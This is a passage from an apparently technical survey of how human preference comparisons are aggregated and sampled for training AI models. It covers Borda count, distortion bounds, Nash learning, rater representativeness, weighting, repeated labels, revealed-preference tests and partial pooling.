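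Many ways of combining rewards violate this requirement. Suppose developers want to maximise the reward of whoever is worst off. Rater A gives y₁ and y₂ rewards of 0 and 1, and rater B gives them 5 and 2. The lowest reward is 0 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, so y₂ is better by this rule. If we add 10 to both of A's rewards, the lowest reward is 5 for y₁ and 2 for y₂, so y₁ is better. y₁ has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule meets the requirement only if it is *affine*, meaning a weighted sum of the raters' rewards, possibly plus a constant. They consider equal weights the natural choice, but acknowledge that policymakers may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

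The proof covers only rules that score an answer by the rewards it gives, without comparing it with other answers. Shirali and colleagues point out that Borda count also meets the requirement, because it compares each answer with its alternatives. A rule can protect the worst-off in the same way, by measuring how far each answer falls short of each rater's favourite. In the example, y₁ gives A one unit less than A's favourite, and y₂ gives B three units less than B's. Minimising the largest shortfall therefore means choosing y₁, whatever constants we add. So the argument rules out comparing how well off people are in absolute terms, but not concern for the worst-off.

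Average reward also depends on what a unit of reward measures. In the Bradley–Terry model, a large difference in reward means that a rater chooses consistently, not necessarily that the rater cares a great deal. A careful rater may almost always pick the clearer of two answers, while a hurried one does so only 60 percent of the time, even if clarity matters equally to both. The average would then give more weight to the careful rater. The affine result does not address this problem because it assumes that the same function σ describes everybody's choices.

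Borda count limits how much weight any one person can have. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this could be an advantage, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours answers that are acceptable to many people over divisive ones, which critics think leads to bland answers. The example about summaries can support either view. With a medium summary, nobody loses more than three units compared with their favourite, while with a long one some raters lose four. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would therefore choose medium, the same result as Borda's rule.

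In other cases, Borda's rule lets a majority's weak preference override a minority's strong one. Suppose 90 percent of raters prefer y₂ to y₁ by 0.5, and the other 10 percent find y₂ offensive and prefer y₁ by 10.5. Then y₂ wins 56 percent of comparisons and gets the higher score, even though y₁ has the higher average reward and is better for the worst-off raters.

Raters can also manipulate the Borda count by exaggerating. If developers draw the three answers in the first example equally often, y₁ has the highest count, at 0.524. Type B raters would rather y₂ came first. If they chose y₃ over y₁ 90 percent of the time, instead of their honest 73 percent, the count of y₁ would fall to 0.496 and y₂ would come first with 0.507. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also concludes that raters can manipulate this kind of training when their comparisons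 are anonymous.

Protecting the worst-off requires more information than one comparison per rater. Two answers may each win half the time because everyone is indifferent, or because half of the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to tell such populations apart in some models.

### How much welfare can be lost

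Even if developers cannot find the answer with the highest average reward, they may be able to find one that is nearly as good. Gölz and colleagues study how close they can get. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The larger β is, the more reliably users choose what is better for them. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

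If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of Borda's rule is higher than this but at most the square of it:

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda's rule |
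|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees are worse when users choose more reliably. People make more errors when the answers are close in value, so how often they err is evidence of how much better one answer is. If everyone always picked the better answer, comparisons would provide no information about how much better it was.

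To see where the lower limit comes from, let β be 5, and suppose 2.5 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from each of the others. Every answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons against every other, and a small adjustment to these numbers makes it exactly half. No method can then identify a from the comparisons, even though its average utility is about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times that of each other answer, which is less than 0.01.

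*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of giving each answer a score, it looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. Such a mix exists even if majorities form a cycle. Gölz and colleagues derive the guarantee from the inequality

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β,

which holds for all utilities u and v between 0 and 1. Let U be the average utility of the Nash mix and U* that of the best mix. The Nash mix wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one, so averaging the inequality over users and answers gives 0 ≤ U/4 − ℓU*. Hence U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower limit above.

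Standard training can do much worse than Borda's rule when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose β is 5 and users have the following utilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does (3.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent). If c makes up 99.5 percent of the answers that developers draw for comparison, b gets a higher score than a, although 71 percent of users would choose a over b. This does no harm if the model can answer c. But if the original model almost never writes c and the trained one has to stay close to it, training will favour b over a, even though a's average utility (0.195) is almost eight times b's (0.025).

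Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with β, and has no upper limit for a given β if developers may choose the two answers in a pair jointly. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in all these cases. The example requires an extreme mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get without such a mismatch.

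All these results concern the average over all users, so a method with low distortion can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that developers draw up in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method still needs only one comparison per user, but it requires data on which groups each user belongs to, and it can give different groups different answers. Each group's distortion is at most the limit in the table above, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group.

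The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members want the same thing. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost nothing is lost. This condition is a weaker version of identical preferences after controlling for observables, since members need to agree only on the best answer. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, dividing users into groups does not improve the guarantee.

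Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results on other people's ratings. The average distortion for the group that fared worst was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But developers have to name the groups in advance, and a minority within a named group can still do badly if nothing on record sets its members apart.

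## Who is sampled, and who answers which question

Fitting scores well does not help if the comparisons come from the wrong people, or if the right people answer the wrong questions. Developers can treat many raters' comparisons as evidence about a population if three requirements hold:

1. The people they invite resemble the intended population.
2. The people who take part resemble those they invited.
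3. The questions each rater answers do not depend on that rater's preferences.

Pollsters have long dealt with the first two. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference data set to running a survey. It recommends defining the target population, setting quotas and using several channels to reach under-represented groups.

The second requirement can fail even if the first holds. Suppose developers invite 1,000 people, half of whom like chatty answers and half terse ones, as in the population. If 30 percent of those who like chatty answers take part, but only 10 percent of those who like terse ones, then 150 of the 200 raters, or 75 percent, like chatty answers. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same percentage if they took part at the same rates.

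Pollsters usually meet the third requirement by asking everyone the same questions. Raters of AI answers mostly see different questions from one another, often ones they wrote themselves.

### The right people with the wrong questions

Suppose half of the raters, group A, rank three answers z ≻ x ≻ y, and the other half, group B, rank them y ≻ z ≻ x. Both groups are present in the right proportions and everyone takes part. But members of A compare only x with y, and all choose x, while members of B compare only y with z, and all choose y.

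In the pooled data, x is always chosen over y, and y over z, so the fitted scores rank the answers x ≻ y ≻ z, even though every rater prefers z to x. The comparisons contain no contradiction that might alert the developers, and adding more raters would only confirm the ranking.

Now suppose the developers assign the three possible pairs at random:

| Pair | Group A chooses | Group B chooses | Result with random assignment | Result in the original data |
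|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | y | even split | x always wins |
| y and z | z | y | even split | y always wins |
| x and z | z | z | z always wins | no comparisons |

On average, z now wins 75 percent of its comparisons with the other two answers, y wins 50 percent and x wins 25 percent. The fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, so they give the same order, z ≻ y ≻ x. If the developers randomised only the two original pairs, all three answers would get the same score. This would remove the false conclusion that x is better than z, but the developers would not see that everyone prefers z to x until some raters compared the two.

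Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the requirement formally. Let a question s consist of a prompt and two answers, let L(s) be the choice a rater would make if shown s, and let S be the question the rater actually sees. The requirement is

L(s) ⊥ S for every question s.

This corresponds to Goldin and Reck's frame exogeneity, with questions in place of frames. Every question of interest must also have some chance of being asked. The example violates both conditions. Everyone who compares x with y chooses x, although only half of the population would, and nobody compares x with z.

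Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model may learn from this that such answers suit anyone who asks about a niche topic. Recording who is an expert helps only if both experts and non-experts judge each kind of answer. In the example with groups A and B, an observer who knew every rater's group would still have no data on how either group compares x with z.

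To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated two kinds of raters, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness. They used the Anthropic data, in which some prompts ask for assistance and others try to provoke harmful answers. When each kind of rater judged only the matching kind of prompt, the reward models correctly predicted fewer than 55 percent of the raters' choices on the other kind, hardly better than guessing. The models did this poorly even though they had information about each rater's aim. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the assignments, and some model designs used the mixed data better than others.

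Some methods break the third requirement by design. Liu and colleagues describe algorithms that choose both each question and the rater who answers it, to learn as much as possible on a limited budget. A common version assumes that all raters share one reward function and differ only in how reliably they choose by it. If that assumption holds, sending each question to the most reliable rater saves money and does no harm. But if the reliable raters also want something different from the other raters, the method can recreate the problem of groups A and B.

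### Who the raters are

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Long Ouyang and colleagues, who developed the model, acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. Anthropic's data set from the same year contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each. Many preference judgements still come from very small groups, sometimes a developer's own staff, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

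Other projects have sampled more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected conversations about values and controversial topics. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a large survey and then built a separate data set, Community Alignment. OpenAI used the survey described in *Collective alignment* (2025) to revise the Model Spec, its statement of how its models should behave.

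Two more data sets followed in 2026. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, which ranks 28 models by people's comparisons. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) generates comparisons from people's answers to international surveys of values.

| Data set | People | Countries | Recruitment | Who chose the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | mainly the US and Southeast Asia | contractors | mostly OpenAI's customers |
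| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 (by birth) | online platform Prolific, with census quotas in the UK and US | the raters |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 | 5 | polling company YouGov, nationally representative | the researchers |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | hired through a data-labelling platform | both |
| OpenAI's survey | about 1,000 | 19 | people who could read English | OpenAI |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 | 2 | Prolific, with quotas for 22 groups | the raters |
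| PLURAL | 2,000 | 20 | drawn from nationally representative surveys | language models |

A sample drawn from many countries can still represent the world poorly. Over 40 percent of PRISM's participants came from the UK or the US, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and every participant spoke English. About a third of the people in OpenAI's survey lived in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring participants to read English biased the selection.

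Even with quotas, samples can also differ from the population within a country. Kirk and colleagues ordered samples from Prolific that were supposed to match the UK and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, but the people who took part still differed somewhat from the census populations. In Community Alignment, only 2,215 of the 3,603 raters belong to the subsets that the researchers balanced on these characteristics.

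The second requirement is the hardest to check. On a platform like Prolific, people sign up for studies that appeal to them, so there is no fixed list of invited people to compare the participants with. Losses after that point are easier to see. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) found usable comparisons from 1,394 of the 1,500 PRISM participants when they prepared the data for *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. The missing 7 percent could matter if, for example, people who disliked all the models were more likely to give up.

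The survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to meeting all three requirements. YouGov matched each national sample by age, gender, education and region, and in the US also by race. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60 and chose among four answers, including three that the researchers selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. Because participants did not choose their prompts, differences in their interests cannot explain this variation. People willing to take surveys may still differ from those who are not.

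PLURAL also starts from people who answered a common questionnaire, but they never compared any AI answers. Language models turned each person's survey responses into about 250 imaginary prompts, each with one answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. A statistical model correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89 percent of the time using the original survey and 78 percent of the time using the generated comparisons. The comparisons therefore keep much of the survey's information about national differences, but they depend on the language models' predictions of which answers people with given values would prefer.

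### When raters write their own prompts

PRISM's participants could talk about anything, or about something that mattered to them or was controversial where they lived. Their choices show what people want to discuss, but they also led different groups to judge different material. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. When Kirk and colleagues tested whether personal characteristics predicted the topics people chose, 11 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

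The overlap was still considerable. Kirk and colleagues found that 84 percent of clusters of very similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would have made them. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked "Does God exist?" People also rated models differently when they had asked the same thing, so choice of topic does not explain all the disagreement.

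However, it may explain some of the differences between groups. Among the 21 models in PRISM, one from Mistral ranked seven places higher with participants in Africa than overall, and one from Meta ranked seven places lower with those in Asia. Rankings also changed with the kind of conversation. Zephyr did well on controversial topics and worse when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A group that raises more controversial topics will therefore seem to like Zephyr more, even if its members have the same tastes as everyone else. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by including equal numbers of each kind of conversation, but this does not equalise the topics within each kind.

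Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific, found that model rankings differed most between age groups. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were almost tied, so small differences in taste could move them several places.

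These participants chose their own topics too, so the age groups may have asked about different things. An algorithm also decided which models each group compared, based on that group's earlier choices, to concentrate on close contests. The statistical analysis can correct for this if its assumption about how scores lead to choices is right. Otherwise, groups may get different rankings only because they compared different pairs of models.

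Community Alignment combines both approaches. Some conversations start with a prompt from the researchers and others with one from the rater. The rater writes all later messages. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers. These prompts are the most useful for comparing groups, provided who saw each prompt was unrelated to their preferences.

Random assignment cannot reveal a preference for an answer that nobody sees. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models expressed a narrow range of values in English. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers included one that reflected traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. In simulations with an AI judge in place of raters, training on these more varied answers taught models to express any of the values the researchers tested,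 while training on the usual answers barely changed the models.

### Weighting by group

If a sample contains too many people from one group, developers can give each of them less weight. Suppose half of a population is under 40, but 80 of 100 raters are:

| | Share of population | Raters | Raters who prefer y₁ | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 80 | 48 (60%) | 0.625 |
| 40 and over | 50% | 20 | 4 (20%) | 2.5 |

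Without weights, 52 percent of raters prefer y₁. Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so an older rater counts as much as four younger ones. The weighted figure is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20, or 40 percent, which means most of the population prefers y₂.

This is correct if the raters in each age group are typical of that group. Suppose instead that all the older raters use a computer every day, but only a quarter of older people in the population do, and 60 percent of the rest prefer y₁. Then half of all older people prefer it (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60), and the true figure for the population is 55 percent. Weighting increased the error from 3 percentage points to 15 because it gave more influence to the least typical raters.

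Weighting cannot represent a group that is missing from the sample entirely, such as people who cannot read English. It also doesn't correct for which group was asked which question. Groups A and B already had the right weights, and no other weights would have produced a comparison between x and z.

With seven characteristics, there are also far more combinations than raters, so researchers usually match each characteristic separately. A sample can then have the right numbers of women and old people but hardly any old women. Petrova and colleagues instead estimate separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics and add them up, which works if, for example, age affects preferences in the same way in every ethnic group.

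Sana and colleagues applied weighting to the training of a language model. They minimised

(1 / Σ wᵢ) Σ wᵢ Lᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of rater i and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that rater's comparisons. Using the average ensures that someone who makes 100 comparisons does not count ten times as much as someone who makes 10.

Each rater's weight is their chance of being selected in a lottery like those used for citizens' assemblies. The lottery draws one panel of 145 PRISM raters from possible panels that match the US population on seven characteristics. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on a single such panel. They had GPT-5.2 judge the models' answers by 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted model beat a model trained with all raters weighted equally in 52 percent of comparisons, and the single-panel model beat it in 62 percent.

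This is weaker evidence for representative sampling than it seems. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting is equivalent to averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if the panel succeeded because it matched the population, weighting should have helped about as much. The panel's larger gain may be due to the particular 145 people drawn, or to training on each of their comparisons about 20 times. The second explanation is less likely, because the order of the models stayed the same when the researchers shortened the training. Only 56 of the 145 people were based in the United States. The others matched Americans in characteristics such as age and religion, which Sana and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect proxies for values.

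### Which population to represent

The choice of population can change which model seems best. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants from the US sample, picked the model with the highest average rating among them, and checked how well it suited different groups. When they drew only men, the chosen model tended to be worse for the sample as a whole. When they drew only white people, the chosen model was worse for people who were not white, but at least as good for the whole sample as models chosen from representative draws, so a developer who checked only the overall average would have seen no reason to include anyone else.

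A sample of a model's current users leaves out many of the people it serves badly, because people who find a model unhelpful tend to stop using it. This is a drawback of making the sample represent users, which some people favor because users are the ones who have to work with the model's answers and know what they need. Developers also have to decide whether to count users or conversations. If a tenth of users have half of the conversations, sampling conversations gives each of those users nine times as much influence as other users.

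Another view is that the sample should represent citizens. A widely used model can influence education, news and politics, which affects even people who never use it. OpenAI writes that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Asking a cross-section of the public gives everyone an equal say, which is also the idea behind citizens' assemblies. But citizens may know little about a topic, and someone has to decide which country's citizens to ask. If every person in the world counted equally, India would have about four times the weight of the United States.

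A third possibility is to sample the people affected by a model's answers. If someone asks for help writing manipulative political messages, the user may be pleased with the result while the recipients are harmed. Kirk and colleagues warn that raters' preferences can conflict with other people's interests, and that some people may be better placed than others to judge what is harmful. OpenAI's survey asked people about individual prompts and did not capture risks such as mass political persuasion. The company considered these risks separately when it decided which changes to adopt.

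The argument for including affected people is strongest when they bear most of the harm from a bad answer and have no say in the conversation. They are also the hardest group to sample, because nobody keeps a list of them and the group changes from one question to the next. For advice about treating an illness, they might be patients and carers. For software that screens job applications, they would be the applicants, most of whom never write a prompt.

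## What several choices from each person make possible

If developers know which labels came from the same rater, they can measure some of the differences between raters that they would otherwise have to make assumptions about. For example, the two populations described earlier both choose y₁ over y₂ in 60 percent of comparisons. In population 1, every rater chooses y₁ 60 percent of the time. In population 2, 70 percent of raters choose it 85.6 percent of the time and the other 30 percent almost never do.

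Suppose each rater labels the pair twice and makes independent errors. In population 1, a rater's two labels agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. In population 2, the probability is

0.7 × (0.856² + 0.144²) + 0.3 × (0.002² + 0.998²),

or about 83 percent. Out of 50 raters, we would expect about 26 to agree with themselves in population 1 and 41 in population 2, so even a small study would usually tell the two apart.

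*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i chooses y₁, and let p̄ be its average over all raters. Labels from two different raters disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). Two labels from the same rater disagree with a probability equal to the average of 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all raters. The first probability exceeds the second by twice the variance of pᵢ across raters. In population 1, both are 48 percent, so all raters have the same probability of choosing y₁. In population 2, they are 48 and 17 percent, so the variance is about 0.15.

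The calculation goes wrong if raters remember their first answer and repeat it. If half of the raters in population 1 do this, 76 percent of raters give the same answer twice, and an observer would infer lasting differences that do not exist. Raters may also make the same mistake twice, for example by always choosing the answer on the left. Swapping the positions of the answers the second time would expose that habit, but repetition can't expose a mistake that a rater makes however the answers are arranged.

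Raters with no preference still have to pick something. Suppose raters split evenly between two answers and repeat their own earlier choices half of the time. They may have preferences but express them very unreliably, or they may all consider the answers equally good and choose at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting some raters abstain distinguishes these cases. In their simulations, a program had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, give different people different answers, or ask for more information. It chose reliably only when it had both repeated labels and abstentions.

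Two labels per rater are still not enough to show which answer has the higher average reward. In a hypothetical population 3, half of the raters choose y₁ 99.1 percent of the time and half choose it 20.9 percent of the time. As in population 2, y₁ wins 60 percent of comparisons and 83 percent of raters choose the same answer both times. But the average reward is 1.7 higher for y₁ in population 3 and 0.55 higher for y₂ in population 2. A third label would help, because 49 percent of raters in population 3 would choose y₁ all three times, compared with 44 percent in population 2, but detecting that difference would take hundreds of raters.

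### Separating attention from taste

Following people over several choices can also help separate what they want from what they notice. *Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2020) studies people who consider only some of the options on a menu. In the paper's main model, each person can consider a fixed number of options, called their *capacity*. The person considers a random set of that size and chooses the best option in it. The observer wants to know how many people have each capacity.

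If everyone has the same tastes, one choice per person from a single menu is enough to work out how many options people consider. Suppose 70 percent of people choose the best of three options, 20 percent the second best and 10 percent the worst. People choose the worst option only if they consider nothing else. Those who consider a single option end up with each of the three equally often, so they make up 30 percent of people. They are also half of those who choose the second best option. The other half, 10 percent of all people, consider two options and miss the best one. This happens to a third of the people who consider two options, so that group makes up another 30 percent. The remaining 40 percent consider all three.

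This reasoning fails if tastes differ, because people who choose the third option may like it best. Dardanoni and colleagues show that one menu is still enough for almost any distribution of tastes that the observer already knows. But if the observer does not know the distribution, one menu cannot separate attention from taste. For example, if 60 percent choose the first of two options, it may be that everyone considers both and 60 percent prefer the first, or that half consider only one option, picked at random, and 70 percent of everyone prefer the first.

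Observing the same people again can resolve this. Suppose they choose between two options on two occasions:

| | Option 1 the second time | Option 2 the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 the first time | 48.4% | 19.6% |
| Option 2 the first time | 19.6% | 12.4% |

People who consider only one option choose at random, so they are spread equally over the four possible pairs of choices on the two occasions. Dardanoni and colleagues assume that, among people with the same capacity, tastes on one occasion are unrelated to tastes on another. Among people who consider both options, the ratio of option 1 choices to option 2 choices on the second occasion must therefore be the same whatever they chose on the first.

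In the table, the ratios are about 2.5 and 1.6. If we subtract 10 percentage points from every cell, the figures become 38.4, 9.6, 9.6 and 2.4, and both ratios are 4 to 1. No other number makes the ratios equal. So 40 percent of people consider only one option, and 80 percent of the others prefer option 1.

Two occasions are enough here because there are only two options. For menus with more options, Dardanoni and colleagues prove that three occasions are enough for almost all distributions of tastes, provided every capacity from one option to the whole menu occurs in the population. The choices then also show how many people rank each option first, second and so on, but generally not how many hold each complete ranking, for the same reason as in Fishburn's example.

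The method assumes that a person's capacity stays the same from one choice to the next but their tastes change, instead of assuming that everyone has identical tastes. This may be reasonable if the menus cover unrelated things, such as phones, hotels and insurance. It is less plausible if people choose between the same two drinks every day. If some people consider both drinks but want each one on half of all days, the method would wrongly count them as considering only one.

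### Choosing from three answers

A rater who picks the best of three answers makes two linked comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that these linked comparisons can reveal differences between raters that single comparisons of two answers cannot.

They assume that a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as how formal or detailed it is. The weights, β, differ between raters, and the observer wants to know their distribution. Suppose half of the raters have weights β and half have the opposite weights, −β. If d is the difference between two answers' features, the share of raters who choose the first answer is

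½σ(β·d) + ½σ(−β·d) = ½.

Every pair splits evenly, whatever β is, just as it would if nobody cared.

Now let formality be the only feature, with a value of −1 for a casual answer, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a formal one. If nobody cares about formality, each answer gets a third of the choices. If half of the raters have a weight of 2 and the other half −2, each group chooses the neutral answer only 12 percent of the time, and the casual and formal answers each get 44 percent of all choices, so one choice per rater is enough to show that the raters are split.

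To prove that choices from three or more answers identify the whole distribution of β, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari from 2012. It requires four conditions:

1. The distribution does not have too many extreme weights. Normal distributions, for example, satisfy this condition.
2. The features of each answer vary continuously and in every direction around zero.
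3. The weights are independent of the answers that a rater sees.
4. Each rater chooses from at least three answers.

The theorem also assumes that choices follow the many-answer version of the Bradley–Terry model. These assumptions explain why the theorem does not contradict Fishburn's example, in which people can have any ranking and the options have no features. The second condition is hard to meet with real text, because developers can't vary one feature of an answer freely while holding the others fixed. The third condition fails if raters write their own prompts and their interests are related to their tastes.

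Chidambaram and colleagues prove their negative result only for one comparison per rater, though they describe it as applying to any finite number. In the example with formality, a second comparison would reveal the split. If raters chose twice between a neutral and a formal answer, those with weights of 2 or −2 would make the same choice both times 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for raters who do not care about formality.

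With many varied comparisons from each rater, the observer can work out each rater's weights separately. This takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and enough labels to estimate how often the rater would choose each answer. Reward models for language often use thousands of features, so few raters would supply enough labels.

Having raters choose among three answers instead of two helped only modestly in a simulation with three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated rater made one choice. For the two opposite types, the best models trained on three-way choices predicted 58 percent of preferences correctly, while those trained on pairs predicted 52 and 55 percent. For the third type, the models trained on pairs did slightly better. Models trained on plenty of data that included each rater's type reached 71 to 77 percent. A realistic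 amount of data may reveal little about the types, even if unlimited data would reveal them.

### Testing whether people share a preference

Several choices per person also make it easier to test whether people have the same preference. For purchases, economists usually test this with the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP.

Suppose someone buys a bundle of goods x at prices p. If another bundle y would have cost no more (p·x ≥ p·y), the purchase directly reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y would have cost less, it directly reveals that x is strictly better. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of purchases reveals that x is at least as good as y, no purchase may directly reveal that y is strictly better than x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with every good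 explains them all.

An analyst can test whether several people could share a preference by treating their purchases as one person's and checking whether they satisfy GARP. Suppose one shopper buys four packets of tea for $8 when four packets of coffee would have cost $4. Another faces the opposite prices and buys four packets of coffee for $8 when the tea would have cost $4. Taken together, the purchases reveal that the tea is strictly better than the coffee and also the reverse. This violates GARP, so the shoppers do not share a preference.

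Passing GARP is much weaker evidence than failing it. If each shopper spends the $8 on eight packets of whichever drink is cheaper, neither could have afforded the other's purchase, so the pooled data satisfy GARP even if one shopper dislikes tea and the other dislikes coffee.

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, use such tests to put limits on the smallest number of groups consumers can be divided into so that a single utility function explains each group's purchases. Any division that works gives an upper limit. If the analyst finds four people, no two of whom can share a utility function given their purchases, there must be at least four groups.

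Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, represents a simpler version of the problem as a graph. Each person is a point, and a line joins two people whose purchases directly contradict each other. The minimum number of types is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. For example, if five people form a ring and each conflicts only with their two neighbours, the minimum is three.

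This minimum may be far below the true number of preferences, because people with different preferences may never make conflicting purchases. More data can raise the minimum but never lower it. But mistakes can also raise it, by creating conflicts between the purchases of people who want the same things.

*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2026) divides people into groups many times instead of looking for a single best division. Each time, a computer draws some of every person's purchases at random and goes through the people in random order. It places each person in the first group whose pooled purchases would still satisfy GARP with theirs added, and starts a new group if there is none. The similarity of two people is the share of divisions in which they are in the same group.

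Seror applied this method to the grocery purchases of 480 American households, which cover 379 categories of food over 26 months. On average, two households' purchases were compatible 99 percent of the time, but the households ended up in the same group only 37 percent of the time. This is possible because a contradiction can involve three or more households. One may reveal that x is better than y, another that y is better than z, and a third that z is better than x, although no two contradict each other.

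In a second data set, 686 people chose between lotteries. With one choice per person, the gap between the two percentages was 38 points. With ten, it was 94 points, so on average two people can have shared a group at most 6 percent of the time. Comparing people only in pairs therefore makes them look much more alike than they are.

The 37 percent figure does not mean that 63 percent of pairs have different preferences, because two households with the same preference can end up in different groups if one of them conflicts with a third household. Seror also warns that the similarity of any particular pair depends heavily on the rule for forming groups, while the overall patterns are more stable.

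One such pattern concerns family size. In an earlier analysis of 300 of the households, Seror compared pairs that matched on income, age and education. Pairs of small households were about 2 percentage points more likely to share a group than pairs in which only one was small. Pairs of large households were about 3 percentage points less likely to share one than pairs in which only one was large. Income made little difference. These effects are small, so controlling for such characteristics would leave most of the differences between households in place.

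### Partial pooling

Dividing people into types still treats everyone within a type as identical. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between this and analysing each person separately. It treats each person's preference as a draw from a distribution and uses everyone's choices to estimate that distribution. The estimate for one person then combines their own choices with the estimated distribution.

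Suppose raters compare formal and casual answers, and each rater has a fixed probability pᵢ of choosing the formal one. Across all raters, the formal answer wins 60 percent of comparisons. If a rater has made n comparisons and chosen the formal answer in a share s of them, a standard estimate of pᵢ is

(n × s + k × 0.6) / (n + k), with k = p̄(1 − p̄) / Var(pᵢ) − 1.

The population average counts as much as k of the rater's own labels. The analyst can calculate k from repeated labels. If two labels from the same rater agree 56.4 percent of the time and labels from different raters agree 52 percent of the time, the variance between raters is half the difference, or 0.022. This makes k about 10.

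Here are the estimates for a rater who chooses the formal answer in a fifth of comparisons:

| Comparisons by this rater | Using only this rater's labels | Assuming identical preferences | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| 50 | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 500 | 20% | 60% | 21% |

With five labels, the low figure may be mostly due to chance, so the estimate stays close to the population average. As labels accumulate, the estimate moves towards the rater's own figure. Statisticians call the pull towards the average *shrinkage*.

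Identical preferences are the special case in which the variance is zero. The population average then outweighs any number of the rater's own labels. In population 2, k is only about 0.6, so a single label from a rater gets more weight than the average. The data determine how much to learn from other people, so the analyst does not have to decide in advance how similar people are.

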